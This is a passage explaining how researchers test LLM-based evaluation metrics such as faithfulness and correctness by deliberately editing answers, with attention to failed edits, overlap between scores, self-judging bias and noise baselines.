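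Edits can also fail to do what researchers intended. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to check their edits without telling them which sentence had been edited. The majority did not confirm the intended change for 42 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim overreach. Other edits were supposed to lengthen sentences harmlessly, but the language model making them added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The annotators judged that 67% of the first 46 padded sentences claimed more than the originals. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about padding, so the researchers excluded it. Without this check, a judge that correctly noticed the new assertions would have looked unstable.

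Even a successful edit can change several properties. If an edit changes 14 days to 30 in the shop model's answer, the answer becomes less faithful and less correct, and its citation no longer supports it. All three scores should fall, so a joint drop is not evidence of halo. Researchers can separate faithfulness from correctness by changing 14 to 30 in both the context and the answer. The answer is then wrong but still faithful, so only the correctness score should fall.

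Dhole and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the false sentences and to judge them, which may have made those errors unusually easy or hard for it to detect. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using different model families to write, check and judge the edits.

A confirmed failure is usually more informative than a pass. If people agree that an answer contains an invented claim but its faithfulness score does not fall, the metric misses at least some faults of that kind, however well it correlates with human ratings. A pass shows only that the score responds to one kind of fault, at one size, in one kind of text.

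If a fault also lowers a score meant to detect a different fault, the two scores share something, but the fall doesn't identify what. It could be a general impression of the answer, a list of extracted claims or part of a definition. Researchers also need to measure how much scores move after harmless edits. If rewording an answer typically moves its faithfulness score by 0.05, a fall of 0.06 after an invented claim is added is weak evidence that the claim caused the fall.

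Running the experiment in reverse would make the faults more natural. The shop could take answers that its returns clerk has already rejected, have the clerk repair only the fault, and score both versions. If the fault was an invented claim, the faithfulness score should rise by about as much as its definition predicts, and the context relevance score should not change.
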